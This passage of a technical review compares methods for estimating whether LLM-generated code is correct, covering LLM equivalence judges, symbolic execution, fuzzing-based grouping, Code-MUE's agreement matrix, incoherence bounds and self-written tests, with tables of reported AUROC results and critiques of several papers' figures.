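| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SQL | 487 | 96.7% | up to 45.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, SQL | 303 | 93.1% | up to 42.4% |

The Python check compares actual outputs on 444 LeetCode problems and leaves out cases with runtime errors. Including those cases lowers the purity to 94.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 93.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Programs that agree on every test may still differ on other inputs, so the true purity may be lower than these figures, and some splits that look wrong may be correct.

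The SQL check is weaker because the benchmark's software reports only whether each query matches the reference solution, so two queries that fail for different reasons count as giving the same result. GPT-4o-mini solved only 21% of the SQL problems. If its correct and incorrect queries were scattered at random, two of them would both pass or both fail about 67% of the time, so even an inaccurate judge would produce many groups that look pure.

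The SQL figures for wrong splits are upper bounds because they count all correct queries for a problem as equivalent, although two queries can agree on the test database and differ on another. Still, the judge often separates SQL queries. Only 1,032 of GPT-4o-mini's 2,970 SQL programs shared a group with any other program, partly because the model wrote many different wrong queries.

Purity also depends on the generator. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91% of the Python problems, so on many of them all eleven programs probably gave the same outputs, and any grouping would have been pure. A purity of 96% therefore doesn't mean that the judge detects 96% of real differences between programs. Measuring that would require counting how many pairs of programs known to differ the judge separates.

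Bouchard and colleagues did not check the judge on Java because Java uses the same prompt and judge as Python. But the functional scores were weaker on Java, and a check could have shown whether the judge was the cause.

### Why wrong merges do more harm than wrong splits

A judge that merges a correct group with a wrong one can make a wrong program look trustworthy. In the earlier example with groups of 8, 2 and 1, suppose the eight programs are correct and the original response is one of the two in the middle group, which are wrong. Merging the groups of 8 and 2 raises the original's equivalence rate from 0.1 to 0.9 and the entropy score from 0.68 to 0.87.

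Now suppose the original is one of the eight correct programs, and the judge splits them into groups of five and three. The rate falls from 0.7 to 0.4 and the entropy score from 0.68 to 0.48. A reviewer may waste time on a correct program, but no bug gets through. Bouchard and colleagues therefore consider wrong merges more serious than wrong splits, and their checks suggest that the judge makes fewer wrong merges.

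Wrong splits still hurt the ranking if the judge splits correct programs more often than incorrect ones, which could happen when a problem has many good solutions in different styles. They can also make scores too low to read as probabilities. The equivalence rate had an ECE of 0.20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python. Since no score can be above 1 and 91% of the programs were correct, overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of that error. The rest must come from scores that were too low, which may reflect real differences between the samples as well as the judge's mistakes.

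### Changing the judge or the order of the samples

Bouchard and colleagues repeated the scoring with two other judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the AUROC of two of the scores for each judge, starting with the original, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Generator and language | Score | Flash | Flash-Lite | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Python | Entropy | 0.829 | 0.834 | 0.829 |
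| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Python | Rate | 0.826 | 0.829 | 0.814 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Python | Entropy | 0.859 | 0.852 | 0.836 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Python | Rate | 0.856 | 0.842 | 0.824 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SQL | Entropy | 0.745 | 0.752 | 0.711 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SQL | Rate | 0.702 | 0.700 | 0.637 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SQL | Entropy | 0.840 | 0.828 | 0.825 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SQL | Rate | 0.782 | 0.791 | 0.756 |

As a judge, Flash-Lite did about as well as Flash. GPT-4o-mini usually did worse, and the largest loss was 0.065, for the equivalence rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro's SQL. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the equivalence rate lost more than the entropy score in every pair of rows, which is consistent with entropy being less affected by a few wrong verdicts about one program.

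GPT-4o-mini had no consistent advantage when judging its own programs. For Python, using it as the judge reduced the entropy score's performance by 0.023 on its own programs and did not reduce it on Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For SQL, the reduction was smaller on its own programs (0.015) than on Gemini 2.5 Pro's (0.034).

The order of the samples could also affect the scores, since it determines which programs become representatives. To test this, the team took 100 problems for each of the same four pairs of generator and language, shuffled the samples ten times and recomputed all three scores. The highest and lowest AUROC usually differed by 0.02 to 0.05. In nine of the twelve cases, any two runs correlated at 0.94 or higher.

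Most of this variation may come from the judge rather than the order. The equivalence rate doesn't depend on the order, but on SQL its AUROC varied by 0.05 and 0.06, more than that of either grouping score. The judge must therefore have given different verdicts on the same pairs in different runs. The three lower correlations, between 0.83 and 0.91, all come from Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python. That generator should produce only about nine wrong programs on 100 problems, so a change in the score of one of them can shift the AUROC noticeably.

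### How well language models judge equivalence

Model judges look less accurate in independent tests. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) asked 17 models whether the programs in each of 2,400 pairs were equivalent. Half the pairs were, so guessing would score 50%. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right 78.0% of the time. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.2% overall, and 64.5% on pairs of Python contest solutions that could use different algorithms.

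Such a weak judge can still produce a useful score, because the score combines many verdicts. Let *t* be the chance that the judge accepts an equivalent pair, *f* the chance that it accepts a different pair, and *q* the true share of samples equivalent to the original. The expected equivalence rate is then

$$E[\text{FER}] = t\,q + f\,(1 - q) = f + (t - f)\,q$$

As long as *t* is greater than *f*, a higher *q* gives a higher expected rate, so the judge's mistakes shrink the expected differences between programs but don't change their order. With equal numbers of equivalent and different pairs, an accuracy of 64.5% means that *t* − *f* is 0.29. A program that all samples agree with would then score 0.29 higher on average than one that no sample agrees with. If the verdicts are independent, the standard error with ten of them is at most about 0.16.

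That assumption is optimistic. The judge may make more mistakes on hard problems, or misread the original response in the same way in all ten comparisons. But samples from one generator are often nearly identical, which makes many comparisons easier than those in *EquiBench*.

Models in that benchmark tended to call equivalent programs different after heavy restructuring. On code for graphics processors, o3-mini recognized 90.5% of the different pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. It also judged some different programs equivalent. In one case, it correctly accepted an equivalent pair, but still called the programs equivalent after the researchers removed an instruction that synchronizes parallel threads.

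*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2025) found that newer models don't improve on every kind of error. The study used Python solutions to easy contest problems. The table gives the share of correct verdicts on pairs of correct solutions, pairs with one correct and one incorrect solution, and pairs of identical programs after one copy was edited to break it.

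| Judge | Two correct solutions | One correct, one incorrect | Identical except for breaking edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.8% | 67.2% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 70.8% | 86.9% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.8% | 85.2% | 93.0% |

GPT-5.1 merged different programs much less often than GPT-4o did, but it rejected nearly half of the pairs in which both solutions were correct. This may be a good tradeoff for a confidence score, since wrong merges do more harm than wrong rejections. Some of the rejections may be right, because the prompt left out the problem description and two correct solutions can differ on inputs the problem rules out. Bouchard and colleagues' judge also lacks the task description, but its Python prompt is more lenient, so it should reject fewer such pairs.

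Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered the share of broken copies it detected from 81.0% to 65.5%. When Oza and colleagues read the models' explanations, they often found a correct verdict with a wrong reason, such as citing a harmless difference in algorithm and missing the edit that broke the program.

More structured reasoning did improve accuracy in *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether 170 difficult pairs of patches for real software projects were equivalent, meaning that both patches had the same test results. It could read the whole project but not run it. Its accuracy was 78.2% with ordinary reasoning and 88.8% when it had to trace what each test would do under each patch, which took almost three times as many steps. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 93.0% on equivalent pairs, but only from 78.6% to 82.9% on different pairs. About half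 of the remaining errors were wrong merges, in which it judged different patches equivalent.

In one of their examples, a judge that sees only the two patches could wrongly conclude that they are equivalent. Both were meant to print the last two digits of a year, and one of them calls `format`. With Python's built-in `format`, they would give the same output. But in that file, the name refers to a different function, which expects a full date and raises an error when given a number. The judge has to search the project to find this out. This problem may be common in patches to large projects, but it is rare in standalone contest solutions.

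Mang and colleagues (2025) checked GPT-5's verdicts on pairs of SQL queries by hand in *Automated Discovery of Test Oracles for Database Management Systems Using LLMs*. One of the 20 pairs it accepted as equivalent was different, and five of the ten it rejected were equivalent. The samples are tiny, but Bouchard and colleagues found the same pattern of few wrong merges and many wrong splits. In one wrong merge, the first query returned every row of a table and the second kept only rows where `v.c >= v.c OR v.c < v.c`. That condition is true unless `v.c` is NULL, so the second query drops the rows where it is NULL.

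The newest test uses much stronger models. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested five models on 200 equivalent pairs of short programs in two small languages invented for the purpose. The models recognized 90.6% of the pairs as equivalent. GPT-6.1 Sol recognized all of them, while GPT-6 Luna recognized only 66% in the language that reverses the usual meaning of "if" and "while". Because every pair was equivalent, these figures only show how often models wrongly split equivalent programs.

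Wang and colleagues also had the models check individual steps of equivalence proofs. The models agreed with an automated solver on 98.8% of the steps, but they accepted 27 (6.6%) of the 411 steps that the solver had refuted. High overall agreement can therefore hide a higher error rate on false claims, just as high group purity can for the judge.

A model could instead write a proof of equivalence for software to check, which would prevent most wrong merges. With feedback from the checker, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 produced acceptable proofs for more than 97% of the pairs. But the checker handles only these two small languages and follows loops for a limited number of steps, so the approach cannot yet replace a judge that reads ordinary Python, Java or SQL.

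## Grouping samples by running or symbolically executing them

A model that compares programs by reading them can miss a one-character difference that changes what they do. Running both programs on the same input avoids that mistake, because different outputs prove that the programs aren't equivalent. This requires inputs that expose the differences and a safe place to run unreviewed code.

### Symbolic execution

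Symbolic execution replaces a program's inputs with symbols and follows the possible paths through the code, recording the condition for taking each path and a formula for every variable. Suppose one program counts passengers with `age > 60` and another with `age >= 60`. A constraint solver, a tool that finds values meeting a set of conditions, can find that the two counts differ at age 60. Testing random ages from 0 to 99 would hit that value only once in a hundred tries, on average.

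In *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Sharma and David used this technique to adapt semantic entropy to code. They sampled five programs per problem and compared all ten pairs with CrossHair, a tool that runs Python functions on symbolic values. Since a loop can repeat any number of times, the check follows paths only to a limited depth. If CrossHair found no input within ten seconds that made two programs behave differently, they went into the same group. Grouping was transitive, so two programs that both matched a third went into one group even if the check found a difference between them.

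These two rules can hide real disagreement. If three programs behave one way and two behave another way, six pairs differ, and missing the difference in just one pair puts all five programs in one group. If CrossHair missed each difference 10% of the time, independently, all five would end up in one group in 47% of such cases.

Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, raise the opposite objection. Symbolic traces record the states a program passes through, so a loop and a recursive function could count as different even if their outputs always match. The objection fits the definition in Sharma and David's paper, which compares the formulas for all variables on each path. It probably matters less for that paper's experiments, where two programs stayed together unless CrossHair found an input that separated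 them.

The experiments used 831 LiveCodeBench problems. Sharma and David measured correctness as the share of a problem's tests that the model's top-ranked program passed, so a program with a small bug could still score highly. The table gives each score's correlation with correctness for a version of GPT-3.5 on the 239 easy problems. All the scores except token probability measure uncertainty, so their correlations should be negative.

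| Score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Entropy over symbolic groups, weighted by length-normalized probability | −0.56 |
| Entropy over symbolic groups, equal weights | −0.51 |
| Mutual information | −0.22 |
| Semantic entropy with an NLI model | −0.04 |
| Token probability | 0.17 |

The mutual information score measures how strongly a model's new answers depend on an earlier one when the question is repeated with that earlier answer in the prompt. Strong dependence probably means the model is uncertain. Sharma and David suspect that this score did worse because the problems are unambiguous, so it helped little to separate ignorance of the answer from the existence of several good answers.

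For GPT-3.5, the correlations for symbolic groups stayed near −0.5 on medium and hard problems. For CodeGen-6B, a much weaker model, they were −0.24 and −0.31 on easy problems. Equal weights worked about as well as probabilities in both models, so users who can't see token probabilities can also use the method. Bouchard and colleagues found the same when a language model judge formed the groups.

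*Code Is More Than Text* later ran symbolic grouping on its five open-weight models and got average AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.70. For every model, the better of two CodeBLEU scores outperformed it. This is a poor result for a method based on program behavior, and merging undecided pairs may be one cause.

### An entropy formula without weights

Sharma and David illustrate their method with three CodeGen programs for the passenger problem. Each program reads the age from a different wrong part of a text record, so symbolic execution puts each in its own group. The groups have probabilities 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001.

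The usual Shannon entropy, $-\sum p \ln p$, is about 0.005 for these weights. It is close to zero because one program has nearly all the probability, even though no two programs agree. With equal weights, the entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10, the highest possible value for three programs.

The paper instead reports an uncertainty of 7.4. Its formula adds up the logarithms without multiplying each one by its probability:

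$$H = -\sum_{c} \log p(c)$$

The value 7.4 comes from base-10 logarithms; natural logarithms would give 17.0. The formula flags this example correctly, but it gives odd results elsewhere because less likely groups add more to the total. Suppose five programs with equal weights split into groups of four and one. The unweighted formula gives 0.80 for this split but only 0.62 for a split of three and two, which is less decisive. Shannon entropy orders them more sensibly, giving 0.50 for the first split and 0.67 for the second.

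Sharma and David also set a threshold on the score, above which the system withholds the program. They counted a program as correct if it passed more than 90% of its tests, and removed some of the incorrect programs to make the classes less uneven. They report false positives, meaning incorrect programs that the system accepted, of 0.01%. This can't be right as a percentage:

| Score | Accuracy | False negatives | Remainder | Reported false positives |
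|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized weights | 81.2% | 17.5% | 1.3% | 0.01% |
| Equal weights | 77.8% | 20.3% | 1.9% | 0.01% |
| Token probability | 36.5% | 37.3% | 26.2% | 26.8% |

Every program is a correct decision, a false negative or a false positive, so the three shares should add up to 100%. They nearly do for token probability. For the other two scores, the share left after correct decisions and false negatives is over a hundred times the reported false positive rate. Even one false positive among 831 programs would be 0.12%. The two reported rates are probably fractions written as percentages, so 0.01 means roughly 1%. The paper's introduction gives 0.02%, which would fit the 1.9% in the second row. A false positive rate of 1 to 2% is still low, but the system achieved it by rejecting many correct programs.

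### Running programs on generated inputs

Running programs on ordinary inputs is simpler than symbolic execution and works in any language with a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code). Ravuri and Amarasinghe have a language model write inputs for the task, run every sample on all of them, and group the programs whose outputs match exactly. The confidence score is the share of samples in the largest group, and the system returns a program from that group.

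The model writes only test inputs, and the method compares the programs with one another on those inputs. It therefore doesn't need expected outputs, which the model could get wrong. The method assumes that every input has a single correct output, so Ravuri and Amarasinghe exclude tasks with several right answers, such as those that accept a list in any order.

Programs that agree on the inputs may still differ elsewhere. If two programs give different outputs on a fraction δ of inputs, the chance that *n* random inputs miss the difference is

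$$(1-\delta)^n$$

Twenty inputs miss the difference 12% of the time when δ = 0.1, and a hundred inputs miss it 37% of the time when δ = 0.01. Edge cases are often rarer than that. For example, the Codex program that fails on lists without negative numbers would pass almost any test of long random lists of positive and negative numbers.

Code-MUE, from Ren and colleagues, uses edge cases for half of its inputs. It reads the types in the function's signature and supplies values such as zero, −1, very large numbers and empty lists. A language model writes the other half as typical inputs for the task. In the main experiments, the team drew 100 samples per problem at temperature 1 and ran each on up to 20 inputs.

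### Code-MUE's agreement matrix

Code-MUE records how often each pair of programs agrees, which retains more information than sorting them into groups. If program *i* gives the result $o_{ik}$ on input *k*, the agreement between programs *i* and *j* over *n* inputs is

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[\,o_{ik} = o_{jk}\,]$$

Two programs count as agreeing on an input if they raise the same type of error on it. A program with a syntax error counts as agreeing only with itself.

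For *N* programs, these numbers form an *N* × *N* matrix *W*. Dividing it by *N* gives a matrix whose eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$ are never negative and add up to 1. They show how the programs' agreement is divided among separate patterns of behavior. The Von Neumann entropy, which physicists use to describe mixed quantum states, is the ordinary entropy formula applied to the eigenvalues. Code-MUE divides it by its maximum, ln *N*:

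$$U = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\lambda_k \ln \lambda_k$$

Suppose three of four programs agree on every input and the fourth never agrees with them:

$$\frac{W}{4} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. The entropy is 0.56, and dividing by ln 4 gives an uncertainty of about 0.41. Functional entropy gives the same result for groups of three and one, because the eigenvalues equal the group shares when each pair of samples either agrees fully or not at all.

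The two scores differ when programs agree on only some inputs. Code-MUE's uncertainty falls to 0.33 if the fourth program agrees with the others on half of the inputs, and to 0.07 if it agrees on 19 of 20. Exact grouping gives 0.41 in both cases. Code-MUE's lower score could be a weakness, because a program that fails on one edge case is wrong by the usual standard. But counting partial agreement gives a finer ranking, and a difference on one odd input may not matter for the task.

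Generating 100 samples took 93% of Code-MUE's total running time, while executing them took 0.1%. Using five samples instead of 100 cut the total running time by 86%, but lowered the average AUROC from 0.782 to 0.635. With 25 samples, the average AUROC was 0.765.

### What Code-MUE's results measure

Ren and colleagues tested eight models, four closed and four open, on four kinds of task. The table shows the range across models. Spearman correlation compares the order of two sets of values, and −1 means the orders are exactly opposite.

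| Benchmark | Task | Problems | Spearman correlation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Complete a function | 164 | −0.70 to −0.99 | 0.64 to 0.92 |
| MBPP | Write a function | 200 | −0.73 to −0.87 | 0.79 to 0.90 |
| CodeNet | Translate a program | 200 | −0.70 to −0.97 | 0.66 to 0.91 |
| QuixBugs | Repair a program | 40 | −0.50 to −0.98 | 0.54 to 0.82 |

Code-MUE had the highest AUROC in 26 of the 32 model-benchmark pairs, against baselines that use text, embeddings, program length or token probabilities. Five of the six exceptions are on QuixBugs, which has 40 problems, too few for a reliable comparison. On CodeNet, where the text and embedding scores did worse than chance, Code-MUE had an AUROC above 0.8 for seven of the eight models.

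The two right-hand columns measure different things, and neither measures exactly the chance that a particular program is correct. For the AUROC, a problem counts as solved if at least one of the 100 samples passes all the tests. Suppose three samples pass and the other 97 fail in different ways. A program picked at random has a 3% chance of being correct, so a good score should indicate high uncertainty. But the AUROC penalizes high uncertainty here because the problem counts as solved, so this target rewards variety among the samples.

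The correlations have a different problem. The paper says that it compares uncertainty with a yes-or-no label for whether the returned program passes. With such a label, the correlation has a ceiling. If a fraction *r* of the programs pass and every problem has a different uncertainty score, even a perfect ranking gives a Spearman correlation of only

$$|\rho|_{\max} = \sqrt{3\,r(1-r)}$$

If no two programs have the same uncertainty score, the Spearman correlation between uncertainty and passing can have a magnitude of at most 0.87 when half the programs pass. For GPT-4.1-mini on HumanEval, where 94% pass, the limit is 0.41, but Ren and colleagues report −0.987. Ties raise this limit, but a value so close to −1 would need nearly all the passing programs to share one uncertainty score that almost no failing program has.

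The team more likely used the share of each problem's 100 samples that passed. The overall pass rates support this reading. GPT-4.1-mini's rate on HumanEval is 94.14%, which would be 154.4 of the 164 problems, so it must be an average over several samples per problem. Agreement and pass rate are closely linked because correct programs generally give the same outputs. If all 100 samples pass, for example, the uncertainty should be near zero. The correlations are good evidence that Code-MUE can estimate how often a generator solves a problem, but they overstate how well it would predict whether one given program is correct.

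### Disagreement as a lower bound on error

Most scores that compare samples rely on the empirical pattern that consistent generators tend to be right. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) proved a link between disagreement and error. A version appeared at the AAAI conference as *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026).

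Incoherence is the probability that two programs, sampled independently for the same task, give different outputs on a random input. The error is the probability that one sampled program gives a wrong output on a random input. If each input has one right output, two programs that disagree on an input cannot both be correct there. The chance of disagreement is therefore at most the chance that the first program is wrong plus the chance that the second is wrong. Both chances equal the error *E*, so for an incoherence *I*,

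$$I \le E + E = 2E, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad E \ge \frac{I}{2}$$

If two samples disagree on 30% of inputs, for example, the generator must be wrong at least 15% of the time. The bound is loose when disagreement is high. If no two samples ever agreed, the bound would be only 50%, but the true error would have to be 100%, because correct programs would agree with one another.

The bound works in only one direction, since samples with zero disagreement can still share a mistake. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a generator's samples kept returning even integers instead of even digits. Wei and colleagues pool samples from several models to catch such cases.

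Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and 426 MBPP problems, with ten samples per problem at temperature 0.6 and 1,000 inputs generated by fuzzing, which repeatedly changes known inputs in small ways. On average, any disagreement between samples flagged 69% of the MBPP problems and 66% of the HumanEval problems on which the model made at least one observed error. The abstract describes this as finding about two-thirds of incorrect programs, but the percentages count problems rather than programs.

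The average hides large differences between generators:

| Generator | Detected, MBPP | Detected, HumanEval | Error, HumanEval | Error when samples agree, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 92% | 21.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 70% | 9.3% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 72% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 48% | 30% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 28% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
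| Average of 16 models | 69% | 66% | 10.5% | 4.7% |

When Llama's samples agree, the expected error falls from 21% to 3%. Agreement hardly changes the estimate for Claude 4 Opus, because most of the remaining errors appear in all ten samples. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a strong generator but does not show this pattern. Some of the shared errors may come from unclear tasks that every sample interprets in the same reasonable way.

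Drawing more samples improves error detection, with diminishing returns. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two samples detected 40% of the problems with errors, ten detected 72% and fifty detected 81%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased detection from 54% to 81%. Using 10,000 inputs instead of 100 increased it by only six percentage points.

The method never produces false positives in Valentin and colleagues' sense, because a disagreement between samples proves that the generator makes some errors on the task. But it doesn't show which program is wrong. If nine samples are correct and one is not, the method flags the problem even when the original response is among the nine. A team that withheld every flagged response would reject many correct programs.

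The claim also depends on having valid inputs and only one right output for each. Allamanis and Yin show how often that assumption can fail. They compared passing programs with reference solutions and used a language model to discard differences that don't matter to the task. Without this filter, the share of passing programs classified as different rose by 18.8 percentage points. They searched specifically for inputs that cause differences, so ordinary fuzzing would probably find fewer.

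When Allamanis and Yin used the filter, grouping samples by behavior and choosing programs from the largest group raised the pass rate from 40.6% to 44.6%. Without the filter, the pass rate stayed at 40.6%.

### Measuring how far programs disagree

He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, replaced symbolic execution with fuzzing, which takes far less computation. They group programs that behave identically on ten inputs and measure the distance $d_{ij}$ between groups *i* and *j* as the share of inputs on which they differ. An input counts as 1 if only one program crashes, 0.8 if both crash with different errors, and 0.6 if both crash with the same error.

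The team defines two scores. If $p_i$ is the share of samples in group *i* and $o$ is the group of the program shown to the user, they are

$$\text{SDE} = \sum_{i<j} p_i\,p_j\,d_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{DSDE} = \sum_{i \ne o} p_i\,d_{oi}$$

SDE measures how much the samples vary overall, and DSDE measures how much they disagree with one program. Suppose eight of ten samples behave one way, two behave another way, and the groups differ on three of the ten inputs. SDE is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.048, whichever program the user sees. DSDE is 0.06 if the user sees one of the eight and 0.24 if the user sees one of the two. DSDE resembles the functional equivalence rate, but it compares programs by executing them instead of using a judge, and it gives partial credit to programs that agree on some inputs.

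On LiveCodeBench, with only ten samples, DSDE had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84 across four closed models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.5, and SDE had 0.79 to 0.83. These results show how well the methods predict whether one program, the first sample, passes the tests, which Code-MUE's results leave open. On BigCodeBench, where tasks often have several valid outputs, DSDE grouped programs by which of the task's requirements they met, and its AUROC fell to 0.67.

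He and colleagues also ran the incoherence measure on the LiveCodeBench problems and got an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.69. They attribute the gap to their graded distances, and say that incoherence treats disagreement as all or nothing. The definitions don't support that explanation. The chance that two random samples differ on a random input is

$$I = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_i\,p_j\,d_{ij} = 2\,\text{SDE}$$

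Apart from the treatment of crashes, incoherence is therefore twice SDE and should rank programs in the same order. The difference may come from how the team ran the baseline. Valentin and colleagues' procedure compares one random pair of programs per input, which works well with 1,000 inputs but would be very noisy with ten.

In He and colleagues' results, the rows for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini are nearly identical for four of the five scores and identical for one. Such a close match is unlikely because the two models solved 31% and 49% of the problems, so some results may have been copied by mistake.

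Fuzzing in both studies started by default from the benchmark's own test inputs, which developers without tests wouldn't have. He et al. report that their scores remain effective without these inputs.

### Tests that the model writes itself

A single program can also be run against tests that the model writes, including their expected outputs. *Code Is More Than Text* has the generator write ten such tests at temperature 0.8, runs the original response on them, and uses the fraction passed as the confidence score.

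This method needs only one program, so it is faster than comparing samples. With Qwen3-14B on HumanEval, it took 3.06 seconds per problem, while comparing ten samples with CodeBLEU took 7.10 seconds.

The expected outputs can be wrong in two ways. If the model miscalculates an answer, a correct program will fail the test. If the model misread the task when it wrote the program, it may repeat the mistake in the tests, and a wrong program could then pass all ten.

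Despite this, the score did well and was fairly stable across the paper's five models, with an AUROC between 0.738 and 0.764 when averaged over the four sets of Python problems. On MBPP, its AUROC was 0.711 to 0.776, while that of Top-5 token entropy never exceeded 0.616. Writing a few test cases with their answers may be easier than writing a program that handles every case, so the tests can be right when the program is wrong.

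The paper then combines this score with Top-5 entropy and the agreement between written plans. The three scores have different scales, so it first replaces each value with its rank among all the problems in the evaluation set, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The combined uncertainty is a weighted sum of the ranks:

$$U = 0.2\,\tilde{U}_{\text{entropy}} + 0.4\,\tilde{U}_{\text{tests}} + 0.4\,\tilde{U}_{\text{plans}}$$

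| Generator | Best sampling baseline | Tests alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.728 | 0.763 | 0.800 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.700 | 0.745 | 0.747 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.692 | 0.738 | 0.773 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 0.689 | 0.751 | 0.770 |
| Devstral-Small | 0.669 | 0.764 | 0.791 |
| Average | 0.696 | 0.752 | 0.776 |

The combination's average AUROC is 0.776, which is 0.080 above the best baselines, and the tests alone account for 0.056 of that gain. For Qwen3-32B, the other two scores add almost nothing. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on MBPP, removing the tests lowered the AUROC from 0.748 to 0.617, while removing the entropy lowered it only to 0.746. A team with a sandbox could reasonably use the tests alone and avoid generating ten plans per problem.

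The baselines are also fairly weak. They compare samples with CodeBLEU or symbolic execution, and unlike Code-MUE, none groups samples by their outputs on ordinary inputs. The paper left the tests out of its experiments in other languages because of the work needed to build sandboxes.

Ranking also makes a program's combined score depend on the other programs in the set, so a team that scores one program at a time would need to store earlier scores to rank each new program against.

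### When a program or a comparison runs out of time

Every method that runs code needs a time limit, and the methods draw different conclusions when they reach it.

| Method | Limit | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and David | 10 seconds to compare two programs | The programs count as equivalent |
| Ren and colleagues | 5 seconds per program and input | Two programs that both time out count as different |
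| *Code Is More Than Text* | 4 seconds per test | The program fails the test |

Sharma and David's method limits the search for differences between programs. It is most likely to miss differences between complicated programs, because they are the hardest to analyze. Complicated programs may also be wrong more often than simple ones, so grouping them together by mistake lowers the measured uncertainty where it should perhaps be highest.

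Code-MUE is more cautious, because one program may be in an infinite loop while the other is only slow. Ren and colleagues illustrate the effect with problem 83 in HumanEval, which asks how many *n*-digit numbers start or end with 1. A short formula gives the answer, but the generator wrote a loop that checks every *n*-digit number. There are nine billion ten-digit numbers to check, so the program runs out of time. Code-MUE's uncertainty score was high even though the samples were similar and logically correct.

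Even if all 100 samples are identical, timeouts on half of the inputs reduce each pair's agreement to 0.5 and raise the uncertainty to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Whether this is a mistake depends on how the program will be used. Contest problems have time limits, so a solution that is too slow is wrong, and high uncertainty is a useful warning. For a script that only handles small inputs, the same warning would be a false alarm. Code-MUE's extreme inputs could cause more false alarms, because a very large number can make even a good program run out of time.

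## How the scores rank across languages and models

No score predicts correctness best for every language and generator. In the broadest comparison, Bouchard and colleagues applied twelve scores to the same programs in Python, Java and SQL. The table gives the highest AUROC in each family of scores, with the leading family in bold. The functional family contains the three scores that rely on an equivalence judge. Similarity means CodeBLEU consistency for Python and Java, and cosine similarity for SQL. Self-assessment means P(True) or verbalized confidence, whichever did better.

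| Language and generator | Pass rate | Token probability | Functional | Similarity | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 0.770 | **0.829** | 0.813 | 0.815 |
| Python, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 0.773 | **0.867** | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| Python, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67% | 0.797 | **0.859** | 0.795 | 0.830 |
| Python, GPT-4o | 56% | 0.768 | **0.856** | 0.744 | 0.824 |
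| Python, GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 0.779 | **0.859** | 0.766 | 0.752 |
| Java, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 0.644 | **0.665** | 0.662 | 0.616 |
| Java, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 0.652 | 0.628 | **0.690** | 0.623 |
| Java, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | **0.705** | 0.701 | 0.676 | 0.595 |
| Java, GPT-4o | 57% | 0.653 | **0.691** | 0.672 | 0.687 |
| Java, GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 0.632 | **0.695** | 0.658 | 0.640 |
| SQL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 0.623 | **0.750** | 0.726 | 0.695 |
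| SQL, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 0.654 | **0.678** | 0.665 | 0.647 |
| SQL, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 24% | 0.712 | 0.745 | 0.683 | **0.749** |
| SQL, GPT-4o | 29% | 0.706 | 0.778 | 0.721 | **0.818** |
| SQL, GPT-4o-mini | 21% | 0.694 | **0.842** | 0.705 | 0.737 |

The functional family leads in 11 of the 15 pairs of language and model: all five on Python, three on Java and three on SQL. On Java, CodeBLEU consistency leads for Gemini 2.5 Flash and minimum token probability leads for Flash-Lite. On SQL, P(True) leads for Flash-Lite and GPT-4o.

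Judging the family by the best of its three scores is slightly generous, because a team has to choose one in advance. Functional sets confidence, which only counts the groups, still beats every score outside the family in the same 11 pairs. Functional entropy does so in nine pairs and the equivalence rate in eight, with one tie each.

The count also leaves out non-contradiction probability, the only NLI score that remained somewhat informative for code. The equivalence rate beat it in 12 of the 15 pairs, and the reported ranges imply that all three losses were on SQL. Including non-contradiction probability might eliminate some of the functional family's narrow leads on SQL.

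Averaging over the five generators shows how much each score depends on the benchmark.

| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional entropy | 0.851 | 0.674 | 0.756 |
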